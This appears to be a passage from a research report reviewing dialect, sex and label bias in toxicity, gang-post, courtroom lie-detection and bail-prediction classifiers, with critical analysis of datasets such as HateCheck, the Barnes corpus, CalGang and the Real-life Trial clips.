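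The HateCheck test suite separates ordinary swearing from reclaimed slurs more cleanly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review its results for four systems tested in 2021. The systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but classified only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs correctly. The reviewers attribute this gap to training data that contains many examples of swearing for emphasis labelled harmless, but few slurs used in friendship.

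### What annotators bring to the labels

An annotator who sees a tweet without knowing who wrote it may take a friendly phrase for an insult. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets. One group of online workers saw only the text, a second saw the text and its likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the writer's likely race. The workers said whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers in the first group were "yes", compared with 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

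Missing information about the writer therefore seems to explain some of the label bias. However, the second and third groups also read instructions explaining that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" can be harmless when Black people use them, so the experiment tested a short lesson in AAE as well as information about the writer. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

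In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which annotators judge AAE most harshly. In one study, 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives and people with traditional values rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in either study.

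Beliefs mattered far more for posts that were hostile to Black people, where the correlation between racist beliefs and calling the posts racist was −0.57. The weak correlations for AAE don't prove that the labels are sound, because comparing annotators with one another can't detect a misreading that nearly all of them share. The results suggest that recruiting annotators by race alone may not improve the labels much, and that knowledge of the dialect may matter more.

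Changing the training method without changing the labels had little effect in one early attempt. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports that false positives on AAE fell by 2.2 to 3.2 percent.

### Are the tweets really comparable?

One objection to these studies is that inferred dialect is a poor stand-in for race. Sap and colleagues checked this in 2019 with 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, including 3,184 white and 374 African American participants. The correlation between inferred dialect and stated race was only 0.21, which supports the objection, but the gap in scores remained when they used stated race instead. On average, the first classifier gave tweets by African American users a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white users.

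The ratio was 2.1 when the team sorted tweets by inferred dialect instead. The gap by race may be smaller because only some Black users write in AAE, and only some of the time. But the dialect model may also exaggerate the gap by dialect. Davidson and colleagues found the n-word ending in "-a" in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Such a word makes a tweet more likely to enter the AAE sample and raises its toxicity score. Sorting by stated race avoids this problem, so 1.5 is the safer estimate for Black users as a group.

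The more difficult objection is that the AAE tweets may differ in what they say as well as how they say it. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet was equally toxic in both dialects. Davidson and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by looking only at tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "-a", the classifier trained on US workers' labels called 42% of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 35% of white-aligned ones. This restriction reduced the ratio between the two rates from 2.7 to 1.2, and for "hate speech" the gap reversed. But when the shared word was a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled Black-aligned tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, a wider gap than without the restriction.

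Word frequency therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference. Whether a classifier is right to flag these words depends on what they mean to the people using them. A tweet that greets a friend with a reclaimed slur is not abusive, so flagging it is an error however often the word occurs.

The best way to settle the question is to ask people who speak the dialect. Dorn did this for anger, which is closer than rudeness to what a threat classifier is meant to detect. The study used 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area, about half of them dense with AAE features. Dorn took labels for the AAE-dense tweets only from three Black annotators fluent in AAE. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, found anger in 60% of the AAE-dense tweets that contained none, compared with 25% of the other tweets without anger. The language model GPT-4o-mini had a lower false positive rate overall, but its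 rate was 2.8 times as high on the AAE-dense tweets as on the others. It also missed joy four times as often in the AAE-dense tweets.

Three annotators are very few, and about a quarter of the AAE-dense tweets had a label from only one of them. The whole group of annotators labelled the remaining tweets, so the two false positive rates depend on different people's judgement. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because the fluent annotators tended to see more anger than the others did, leaving fewer tweets that a model could wrongly label as angry. Dorn also found that the n-word and constructions like "his ass" influenced the models' answers more than the fluent annotators' labels.

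The models tended to predict more anger in Los Angeles neighbourhoods with a higher share of Black residents, with a correlation of 0.27. Nobody had labelled the millions of tweets, so the correlation alone can't show how much of the predicted anger was real.

### Newer tests

Toxic-bert is an older classifier that anyone can download. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 tweets in each dialect, again sorted by Blodgett's model. The table shows some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

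| Category | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The gap is smallest for threats, the category closest to criminal justice. Both threat scores are very low, so few of these tweets would be flagged at any ordinary threshold. A threat classifier trained on police records could behave quite differently. Ghimire assumed all 20,000 tweets were harmless without checking them, so the objection about content applies to the whole test. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on AAE texts than on mainstream ones.

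Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the firm Tuteliq, argue that classifiers both flag harmless speech and miss real abuse because they judge a message by its vocabulary instead of by what the sender is doing, such as demanding money or isolating someone. Such a classifier could flag the teenager's message about the basketball game and pass a politely worded threat. Raising the threshold would spare more AAE speakers from false flags but leave them less protected from abuse. The team tested five systems in eleven languages but did not test AAE, for which the review relies on the older studies.

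Platforms are now replacing classifiers like Perspective, which is being retired, with language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3, and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o. The 300 test posts each contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. None of the eight systems reliably matched these judgments, and all did worst on slurs reclaimed in Black communities.

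The study covers slurs rather than AAE as a whole. Several of the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The human judges also had an advantage because they were told to assume that the writer belonged to the community, which a moderation system usually cannot know. Chance and Chang tried adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the models' instructions, but this changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

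## Classifiers of gang-related posts in Chicago

Wrongly flagging a post as gang-related can harm its author more than wrongly flagging it as toxic, because police may act on the result. A post flagged as toxic is usually just removed. Much of the research on classifiers of gang-related posts began with the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, a Chicago teenager who called herself a gang member and died in gang violence in April 2014, aged 17. In just over two years, she had posted more than 27,000 tweets about her friendships, her rivalries and the deaths of people she knew.

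### The Barnes corpus

In some Chicago neighbourhoods, outreach workers read young people's posts to learn about disputes and try to calm them before anyone gets shot, but there are far too many posts to read. Desmond Patton, a social work researcher at Columbia University, worked with computer scientists there on a classifier to pick out the important ones. The team looked for grief as well as threats because grief can lead to threats. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018) found that aggressive tweets became more common in the two days after an expression of loss.

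Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016), in *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*, started with about 800 tweets that Barnes and the people she talked to most posted in the weeks around her death. Two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence translated the tweets and explained their tone. Social work students then sorted the tweets into 26 themes, which the team merged into three labels. "Aggression" covers insults, threats, bragging and challenges to authority. "Loss" covers grief, distress and loneliness. "Other" covers everything else, such as relationships or happiness.

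Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, expanded the corpus to 4,936 tweets. They trained a neural network that also took account of a user's recent posts and whom the user was talking to. The table gives the results of their best version.

| Label | Tweets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 329 | 38.3% | 46.4% |
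| Loss | 734 | 78.8% | 73.2% |
| Other | 3,873 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

At these rates, the network would find about 150 of the 329 aggressive tweets in the whole corpus and wrongly flag about 250 others, a false positive rate of roughly 5%. An outreach worker who reads a wrongly flagged tweet loses a few seconds, but a police officer might open an investigation because of it. The Columbia researchers chose to share their data and methods with violence prevention groups and not with the police, but Chang and colleagues let those groups decide whether to involve the police in a particular case.

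An important strength of the corpus is that its aggressive and non-aggressive tweets come from the same social network, so features of the local dialect should be common under all three labels. A classifier trained on it should therefore be unlikely to learn dialect itself as a sign of aggression.

The local language is also narrower than African American English (AAE) as a whole. Chang and colleagues compared several sets of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. The F1 score for aggression was 37.9 out of 100 with embeddings learned from about a million tweets by the same network. It was 27.3 with embeddings from Blodgett's AAE tweets, slightly worse than the 29.3 obtained by starting from random numbers.

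### What outsiders misread

Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, explain why the Columbia team hired two young men, both former gang members, to interpret tweets. The meaning of a post often depended on a person, place or event that the post didn't explain. At first the two men left out much of what the researchers needed, because they didn't realise outsiders lacked this knowledge. The team therefore had them work through tweets with people who knew nothing about gang life, which showed the two men what they needed to explain.

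Some tweets sounded more dangerous than they were. One included the phrases "aint kill yo mans" and "ion kno ya homie", which looked like a denial of involvement in a real killing. The experts recognised them as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Frey and colleagues write that without the experts' help, the team would have wrongly labelled many such quotations as aggression.

Other tweets sounded more harmless than they were. One user wrote "Jay Smokin," which appeared to be about marijuana. The user had named the drug after Jay, a rival the user had allegedly killed, as an insult and a boast. A clapping-hands emoji could stand for shooting someone. "Lacking" meant being caught off guard by rivals, often without a gun.

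Even an expert's translation of a word in one tweet may not apply in another. In the "Jay Smokin" post, the writer also mourns a friend called DMoney, whom police had shot. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user boasts of smoking "DMoney", where the name refers to a dead member of a rival gang. A classifier needs information about the writer's allegiance to distinguish grief from aggression.

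*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) measured how much local knowledge matters by comparing two groups' labels for the same 1,851 tweets with images. The local experts were two African American Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker. The other group was two social work students, one African American and one white, who had trained for the task. The students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggression, while the local experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the groups' disagreements about aggression, the experts had applied the label and the students had not.

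This is the opposite of the pattern in toxicity data, where annotators who don't know AAE tend to see too much hostility. Part of the reason is that the students missed signals in the pictures. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows support and "throwing down" the same sign shows contempt. The researchers also suggest that the students may have wanted to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, while the experts may have feared missing a threat that could get someone they knew killed.

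For drug use, the errors went the other way. When students and experts disagreed about a picture showing a joint, the students had nearly always chosen "substance use" and the experts had not. Students also misunderstood "asl", which means "as hell" in these tweets.

Hiring local experts can therefore increase the number of flags. Labels from these two would teach a classifier to flag more posts as aggression. Some of the extra flags would mark real aggression that outsiders miss, and others may result from the experts' caution. The experts also disagreed with each other on 13.4% of the tweets. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) uses the same tweets. In that study, at least one annotator chose "aggression" for 457 tweets, but a majority did so for only 185. For "loss", the figures were 397 and 308.

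### A classifier that relied on "a" and "on"

A classifier can learn the wrong cues even from good labels. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined the 2018 network by hiding one word of a tweet at a time and measuring how much the score changed. As expected, curses and words such as "dead" had a large influence. But in more than 10% of the tweets that the network classified as aggressive, it relied heavily on words such as "a" and "on".

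To confirm this, the researchers inserted "a" or "on" into 800 tweets where it sounded most natural. Adding "a" changed the network's classification from non-aggressive to aggressive in about 3% of cases, and adding "on" did so in about 5%. Neither word is related to violence, so the correlation is spurious, probably a chance pattern among only 329 aggressive examples.

Zhong and colleagues then asked experts to underline the words that made each tweet aggressive, and trained a new network to give those words more weight. Its F1 score for aggression rose only slightly, from 41.3 to 43.0, but it was less sensitive to some irrelevant words. Inserting "a" changed about 14 classifications instead of 27, and inserting "on" changed 23 instead of 36. Inserting "da", a spelling of "the" that is common in these tweets, changed slightly more than before (12 instead of 9). Because the people who wrote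 the tweets all belong to one community, none of these tests can show whether the network treats one group worse than another.

While underlining words, the experts doubted 39 of the 329 aggression labels, or 12%. One of these tweets cursed "da system" and the state and included a middle-finger emoji. But it also had a sad face, and police had recently arrested someone close to the writer on a drug charge, so the experts decided that "loss" was the better label. Yet the original annotators had agreed almost perfectly about aggression, with a kappa of 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1).

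### Twelve accounts and a city

The University of Texas study *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications* (Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra, 2023) used some of the Barnes tweets, but it aimed to find people affected by gang violence, such as the friends and relatives of victims, so that counsellors or mediators could offer help. The researchers deliberately avoided predicting who belonged to a gang.

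The positive examples came from twelve accounts. Of these tweets, 819 were connected with Barnes and 708 with Lamanta Reese, a Chicago teenager who died in gang violence in May 2017. About 2,800 more were by ten people who often mentioned one or the other. The negative examples were about 48,000 random tweets sent from the Chicago area in August and September 2017.

The researchers tested their classifiers in three ways. In the tweet-level test, the test tweets came from accounts that also appeared in the training data. In the user-level test, the researchers held back one whole account at a time. In the out-of-network test, they trained the classifier on tweets from Barnes's circle and tested it on tweets from Reese's, or the reverse. The table gives precision first and recall second. The researchers considered logistic regression, the design described at the start of this report, their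 strongest model. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and the word list flags any tweet that contains a word from a fixed list associated with aggression or loss.

| Test | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet-level | 84% / 42% | 92% / 24% | 8% / 43% |
| User-level | 48% / 32% | 67% / 23% | 3% / 40% |
| Out-of-network | 93% / 20% | 97% / 17% | 17% / 42% |

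Recall for logistic regression fell by half between the tweet-level and out-of-network tests, which suggests that the model had partly learned the habits of particular people. Precision rose to 93%, which is more puzzling because recognising people not in the training data should be harder. Murthy and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the lower recall.

The word list points to another cause. Its rule never changes, yet its precision ranged from 3% to 17%. Each test used about 9,600 random tweets but a different number of positive ones. According to the study's counts, positive tweets made up roughly 8% of the tweet-level test, 4% of the user-level test and 18% of the out-of-network test. The word list's precision is almost exactly the same as these shares, so it did no better than picking tweets at random. (It includes words as ordinary as "day", "up" and "home".)

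The base rate affects the other models in the same way. If positive tweets had made up only 4% of the out-of-network test, logistic regression's precision would have been roughly 70% instead of 93% at the same error rates.

A larger problem is that the positive and negative tweets differ in much more than exposure to violence. Murthy and colleagues note that AAE was more common in the positive examples. The negative examples came from everyone tweeting in the Chicago area, so this is the sampling mismatch described earlier. The labels make the mismatch worse because they describe authors rather than messages.

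The researchers' filtering of the tweets probably widened the gap. They kept only those random tweets that Twitter had tagged as English, which may have removed some harmless AAE tweets because, as they mention elsewhere in the study, language-detection software performs worse on AAE. They also removed retweets from the negative examples, whereas the positive ones included tweets that Barnes and Reese had retweeted. The Barnes tweets were also more than three years older than the random ones, so a model could have gained accuracy by recognising the slang of 2014.

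The out-of-network test can't reveal these faults. Barnes's and Reese's circles were probably similar in age, neighbourhood and dialect, and differed from the rest of Chicago in all three. A classifier that had learned only how young people in such neighbourhoods write could still have done well on the test.

Murthy and colleagues did look for dialect bias. They ranked the most important words in another of their models, a random forest, and checked how often each appeared in 1.1 million of Blodgett's AAE tweets. The highest-ranked words were also the most common in those tweets. The researchers concluded that the model might be biased and needed more testing before anyone used it.

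This finding is suggestive but weak. "Lol" and "like" are among the most common words in the AAE tweets, but people of every background use them, and a model can rely more on any word that appears often. The researchers didn't check whether the important words were more common in AAE than in other varieties of English. They examined the random forest because it provides a measure of each word's importance, but its precision in the tweet-level test was only 68%.

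The study did not measure the false positive rate for each dialect. The researchers could have run the classifier on AAE tweets by people with no connection to gang violence and on similar tweets in Standard American English (SAE), then compared how often it flagged each. Without that comparison, it is unclear how large the bias is, or whether the method is "fairer", as the study's conclusion puts it. Some of the random tweets may also have come from people who had lost someone to gang violence. The study counts flags on those tweets as errors, although the researchers wanted to find these people.

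### Finding gang members by their hashtags

Murthy and colleagues were reacting against an earlier approach with a more dangerous purpose. Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues (2016) wrote *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter* to help police monitor gang members online. They searched profiles for hashtags such as #FreeDaGuys, which supports friends in jail, and #RIPDaGuys, which mourns the dead. They then inspected each profile for signs of gang membership, including guns, stacks of cash and hand signs. They also added murdered rappers with gang ties and some contacts of the people already found, for a total of 400 "gang member" profiles.

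They believed that "any reasonable analyst would agree" with their judgments, but didn't check them against outside evidence. They also found that relatives of gang members used the same hashtags. The Columbia students' trouble with hand signs is a reason to doubt that analysts can read such profiles reliably. Murthy and colleagues describe a user whose profile had a picture captioned with the name of the Bloods gang, photographs of someone beside piles of money, and tweets containing the word "gang". The captions on the money pictures expressed a wish to see that person again, so the pictures may not have shown the user. The Bloods also weren't on a list of gangs in the user's likely home city.

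In one respect, Balasuriya and colleagues chose their negative examples more carefully than the later study did. Besides 2,000 random US profiles, they included 865 that their hashtag searches had found but that they judged not to belong to gang members. These profiles gave the classifier some examples of how gang members' friends, relatives and neighbours write. Even so, 70% of the negative examples were random profiles.

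Their best classifier for profiles of every kind had a precision of 88%, a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of about 1.2%. But gang members made up 12% of the test data. The researchers cite an estimate of 1.23 million gang members in the United States, which is about 0.4% of the population. If gang members also had 0.4% of Twitter profiles, precision would fall to about 18%.

These figures also depend on the labels being right. The classifier used the text and pictures of the same profiles that the researchers had judged by eye, so a high score shows that it can imitate their judgment. The researchers then ran it on 24,162 new profiles from Los Angeles and ten Chicago neighbourhoods. Nobody had labelled these profiles, and the researchers looked only at the ones it flagged. Some of the flagged profiles shared emojis and curse words with the "gang member" profiles but showed no other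 sign of a connection to a gang.

### Gang databases as a source of labels

Police records of gang membership, which a developer might use to avoid such guesswork, can be unreliable, as the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) shows. In November 2015, CalGang, a database that police across California share, listed more than 150,000 people, of whom 64.9% were Hispanic, 20.5% Black and 8.2% white.

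In most cases, police could add someone to a gang database once an officer had recorded two signs from a list that included gang tattoos, "gang dress", time spent in gang areas and being seen with known members. The most common sign was admitting membership, which police used for 58% of people when first entering them.

The auditor checked the records of 100 people at four law enforcement agencies and found that the evidence on file did not justify including 13 of them. Of the 563 signs recorded against the 100 people, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. The number of people who should not have been included ranged from one of 25 in the Santa Clara sample to seven of 25 in the Sonoma sample.

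Even among the supposed admissions of gang membership, 31 of the 136 that the auditor checked had no adequate basis in the files, and some files contradicted them. Sonoma had listed a man for admitting membership when he was booked into jail and for an arrest "consistent with gang activity". The files showed that he had denied being in a gang and that the arrest was for resisting arrest. Across the whole database, the auditor found 42 people whose recorded ages were under one year when police entered them, including 28 who were recorded as having admitted to being gang members.

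The auditor tested whether the files supported each CalGang entry, so the 13% figure doesn't estimate how many people in the database weren't gang members. Someone with a poor file may still belong to a gang. An entry can also satisfy the rules and be wrong. For example, a teenager who lives in a gang area and has a friend in a gang may meet two of the criteria without ever joining.

The Sonoma sheriff's office rejected the findings, and some researchers defend police data on gangs. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, a study of grief in Chicago gang territories, cites criminologists who consider police measures of gang crime and membership robust. Such measures may be good enough to show how gang crime varies between cities or years, but a text classifier learns from individual entries. The study took its list of gangs from Chicago police but checked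 it with local organisations and young residents.

Even a well-kept gang database would be a risky source of labels for a text classifier. Several of CalGang's criteria depend on where people spend time and whom they know, and both also influence how people speak.

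## Court outcomes as labels in lie detection and bail prediction

Researchers have used court outcomes as labels to train classifiers that judge whether someone giving evidence is lying, and others that predict whether a judge will grant bail. A court decision usually rests on more evidence than an entry in a gang database, but a court can decide a case without ruling on whether each sentence spoken in it was true.

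### From a verdict to a lie

Most datasets for lie detection come from volunteers who lied because researchers asked them to and had little to lose if they failed. Computer scientists at the University of Michigan wanted examples of lies with serious consequences, and in 2015 they released the Real-life Trial dataset. It contains 121 video clips of 56 people, mainly defendants and witnesses, with an average length of 28 seconds. The researchers labelled 61 clips deceptive and 60 truthful. Each clip has a transcript, so developers can train a classifier on the words alone as well as on faces and voices.

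In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2022) explain how the outcomes became labels.

| Speaker | Label |
|---|---|
| Defendant whom the court found guilty | Deceptive |
| Suspect answering questions about facts that police had verified | Truthful |
| Witness whose account police had verified | Truthful |
| Witness speaking in favour of a guilty suspect | Deceptive |
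| Defendant whom the court acquitted or later exonerated | Truthful |

If a defendant denied the crime and the guilty verdict is right, the denial was a lie. But a clip can contain much more than a denial. In one transcript labelled deceptive, the speaker denies any part in a woman's disappearance, then describes a phone call in which he told someone else that she had disappeared. She had in fact disappeared, so the clip contains at least one true statement. *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) describes a companion collection that uses verdicts in the same way. In one of its deceptive clips, the speaker talks about having a drink or two and dancing alone in a bar. A guilty verdict can't show which parts of that account were false, if any.

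The other labeling rules need further assumptions. An acquittal means the prosecution failed to prove its case, not that the defendant told the truth. A witness who testifies honestly in support of a defendant is labeled "deceptive" if the jury convicts.

The companion collection also includes a clip of an exonerated prisoner recalling that the judge gave a longer sentence because the prisoner showed no remorse. The clip is labeled "truthful". If the researchers had instead used a recording of the same person denying the crime at trial, while the conviction still stood, they would have labeled it "deceptive".

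A classifier trained on such labels learns whom juries disbelieved as well as who lied. Suppose that 500 defendants from each of two groups deny their crimes in court. In each group 400 are guilty, and juries convict them all. Juries also convict 10 of the 100 innocent defendants in the first group and 30 of the 100 in the second, a difference like the one the exoneration records suggest. The first group then has 410 deceptive labels and the second has 430, although 400 defendants lied in each. This adds about 0.3 to the weight on the second group's dialect, by the method used earlier for arrests. As with arrest labels, testing the classifier against more verdicts would not reveal the error.

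Şen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know for certain whether each clip is truthful, so they gave each speaker a single label based on the trial's outcome, "with the assumption that the trial outcome is correct". This avoids having to decide which statement was the lie, but the labels then depend entirely on the verdict.

### Denials and memories

The first classifiers trained on the dataset were right 60 to 75% of the time, according to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023). Rada Mihalcea, one of the dataset's creators, said in Popular Science's *Here’s how an AI lie detector can tell when you’re fibbing* that an error rate of 25% was too high for practical use. Other teams soon reported much higher accuracy. In *Can lies be faked?*, Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022) list published accuracies of up to 100%.

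Most of these systems rely on video, and words alone work less well. When Şen and colleagues gave each speaker one label, their best classifier using human-made transcripts was right about 64% of the time. Of the 59 speakers, 35 were truthful, so labeling everyone truthful would have been right 59% of the time, or for about three fewer people.

Automatic transcripts gave a better result, 72%, even though the speech-recognition software made about 60 errors for every 100 words spoken. The improvement may be due to chance, since it amounts to only four more people classified correctly. But the automatic transcripts also included the questioner's words, which could have helped the classifier tell who was under cross-examination.

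Şen and colleagues found that the words most typical of deceptive speakers include "not", "no" and "never", while those typical of truthful speakers include "started", "through", "when" and "years". The researchers suggest that liars concentrate on denying accusations, while truthful people explain past events. However, many of the deceptive clips show defendants, and many of the truthful ones show witnesses or people already cleared. Even an innocent defendant has an accusation to deny, which a witness usually doesn't. "Years" may be on the truthful list because exonerated people talk about their time in prison. Because of this sampling mismatch, a classifier could do well on the dataset by recognising what defendants talk about.

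Dialect could also affect a score. A defendant who speaks African American English (AAE) might say "I didn't have no gun", where a speaker of Standard American English (SAE) would say "I didn't have any gun". "No" ranks above "any" on the deceptive list, so the AAE version could score as slightly more deceptive. The effect might be very small, because "any" is also on the list. The researchers did not test matched AAE and SAE sentences.

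### Women's clips and men's clips

The best evidence of demographic bias in the dataset concerns sex. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, gives the following counts.

| Speaker's sex | Clips | Share labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 76 | 64.5% |
| Male | 45 | 26.7% |

A program that labeled every woman as lying and every man as truthful would classify 82 of the 121 clips correctly. This accuracy of 68% is well within the range of the original results.

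In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya (2022) tested whether software could exploit this imbalance. They trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's sex from the video, without using the lie or truth labels. They then counted each prediction of "female" as "lie" and each prediction of "male" as "truth". This method was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a classifier trained on the lie and truth labels using the same video features.

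The ordinary classifier did better on another measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The classifier's was 69.3%, compared with 59.3% for the method based on sex. The classifier had therefore probably learned something besides sex, though that could have been another quirk of the dataset. When Mambreyan and Punskaya tried leading techniques on an unbiased dataset, the results were no better than chance.

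The experiment shows that a classifier could use sex as a shortcut, but not how much any published system did so. In a version of the test based on hand-annotated facial expressions, Mambreyan found that seven algorithms scored 72 to 78% when trained on the real labels and 60 to 65% when trained only to recognise sex.

Much of the imbalance seems to come from women who appear in many clips. When Şen and colleagues counted each speaker once, 11 of 23 women (48%) and 13 of 36 men (36%) were labeled "deceptive". Guessing that every woman was deceptive and every man truthful would then be right for 34 of the 59 speakers, one fewer than calling everyone truthful. Guessing by sex therefore no longer improves accuracy when speakers are counted instead of clips, although some difference between the sexes remains. Researchers can also balance the sexes when collecting data, as Abouelenien, Pérez-Rosas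 and colleagues did in *Gender-based Multimodal Deception Detection* with a new dataset of 104 people.

### Recognising the speaker

Repeated speakers also inflate the test results. In the original tests, the researchers held back one clip at a time and trained on all the others. If the person in the test clip also appeared in the training clips, the classifier could match a face, a voice or a topic to a label it had already seen. For example, the transcript about the missing woman uses her first name three times. If the training data includes other clips of the same speaker with the same label, the classifier can learn to treat that name as evidence of lying.

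Camara and colleagues kept 110 clips suitable for video analysis, and one person appears in 21 of them. If all 21 had the same label, a program that could recognise only this person and guessed at random about everyone else would be right about 60% of the time.

The remedy is to hold back all of a speaker's clips together. In *Deception Detection in Videos*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017) tested their system only on people who were not in the training data, and it still achieved an AUC of 87.7%. Transcripts contributed little to this result. The score is evidence that recognising individuals can't fully explain the system's performance, but it doesn't rule out the use of sex as a shortcut, because a classifier can recognise the sex of someone it has never seen.

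### The dataset in 2026

Researchers continue to train classifiers on these clips. The clips were part of the training data for a 2025 deception detection competition (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *SVC 2025*) and its 2026 successor (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *SVC 2026*). Both competitions tested whether systems trained on some kinds of recording would work on others. The winning team was right 62% of the time in 2025 and 71% in 2026.

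The second and third teams in 2026 scored about 58% and 57%, but their F1 scores were only 8% and 11%. This gap suggests that their systems put nearly every clip in the same category. The organisers supplied information about faces and sound but no transcripts, so the competition does not test text classifiers. They report how many women and men are in the trial dataset but not how much the labels differ between the two groups.

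The most useful recent evidence on text comes from a comparison by Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb, *Semantics of Subterfuge* (July 2026). They fine-tuned six language models, training them further on the labelled transcripts. They also gave transcripts to models such as GPT-4o without further training, either alone or with four labelled examples.

They first tested each model on a tenth of the dataset, or about a dozen clips. They then used cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, testing on each part in turn and averaging the results. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two labels.

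| Model | Single test | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 77.8% | 62.5% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 62.9% | 62.3% |
| ALBERT, fine-tuned | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 14.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 41.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 84.6% | 78.1% |

DistilBERT scored far higher than BERT on the single test, but the two were practically equal in cross-validation. The test set has so few clips that one more correct answer raises accuracy by about eight percentage points.

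GPT-4o's 78% is the strongest result, but it is hard to interpret. For each test clip, the researchers chose two truthful and two deceptive examples from the training data. In one version, they picked the examples most similar to the clip. They don't mention keeping the same speakers out of both the training and test data, so the examples may have come from the same person or trial as the test clip. GPT-4o might also have recognised a famous case and recalled the verdict. Its low score without examples suggests that it rarely did so unaided, but an example from the same trial could have prompted it.

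Several models in the same study scored 100% on a collection of genuine and fake book reviews, but for the wrong reason. The genuine and fake reviews were about different books, so the word "thriller" appeared only in fake reviews and "Stephen" only in genuine ones.

The DeCour collection of transcripts from 35 Italian criminal hearings has better labels because it marks each utterance separately as true, false or uncertain, so one lie need not affect the label on everything else a person says. The best model in the comparison reached 72% on it. Stanford Law School's *Detecting Deceptive Behavior in Court Hearings and Cross-Examinations* describes a system that searches case documents for evidence supporting or contradicting a witness. A lawyer can check such evidence, unlike a score based on how liars tend to talk.

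None of these studies reports error rates by race or dialect for the Real-life Trial dataset. *Introducing Representations of Facial Affect in Automated Multimodal Deception Detection* (2020) describes the speakers as of "diverse genders and ethnicities" but doesn't give the number in each ethnic group. Even with that information, 56 speakers would be too few for a reliable test. If 12 of the truthful speakers were Black, one mistake would change their false positive rate by about eight percentage points.

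A laboratory dataset from Miami University would be more suitable. It has 20 Black women, 20 Black men, 20 white women and 20 white men, each of whom tells two truths and two lies about people they like or dislike. Race and sex therefore can't predict the label, and no court had to decide who was lying. However, lying about a disliked acquaintance is very different from lying at a murder trial.

### Bail decisions in Uttar Pradesh

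Bail prediction requires fewer assumptions than lie detection because its label is the judge's decision. But that label doesn't indicate whether the decision was fair or whether the person would have been safe to release.

*Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues, 2023) looked for religious bias in a bail classifier. The paper used a random sample of 10,000 cases from the Hindi Legal Documents Corpus, a collection of more than 900,000 documents from courts in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Judges had refused bail in 64% of the sampled cases.

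The researchers used only the facts and the two sides' arguments, because the judge's summary might reveal the decision. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, produced 85 topics. For each case, the researchers took five keywords from its two main topics and added two crime categories chosen by a language model. These seven items were the only input to a decision tree, a classifier that reaches its prediction through a series of simple questions.

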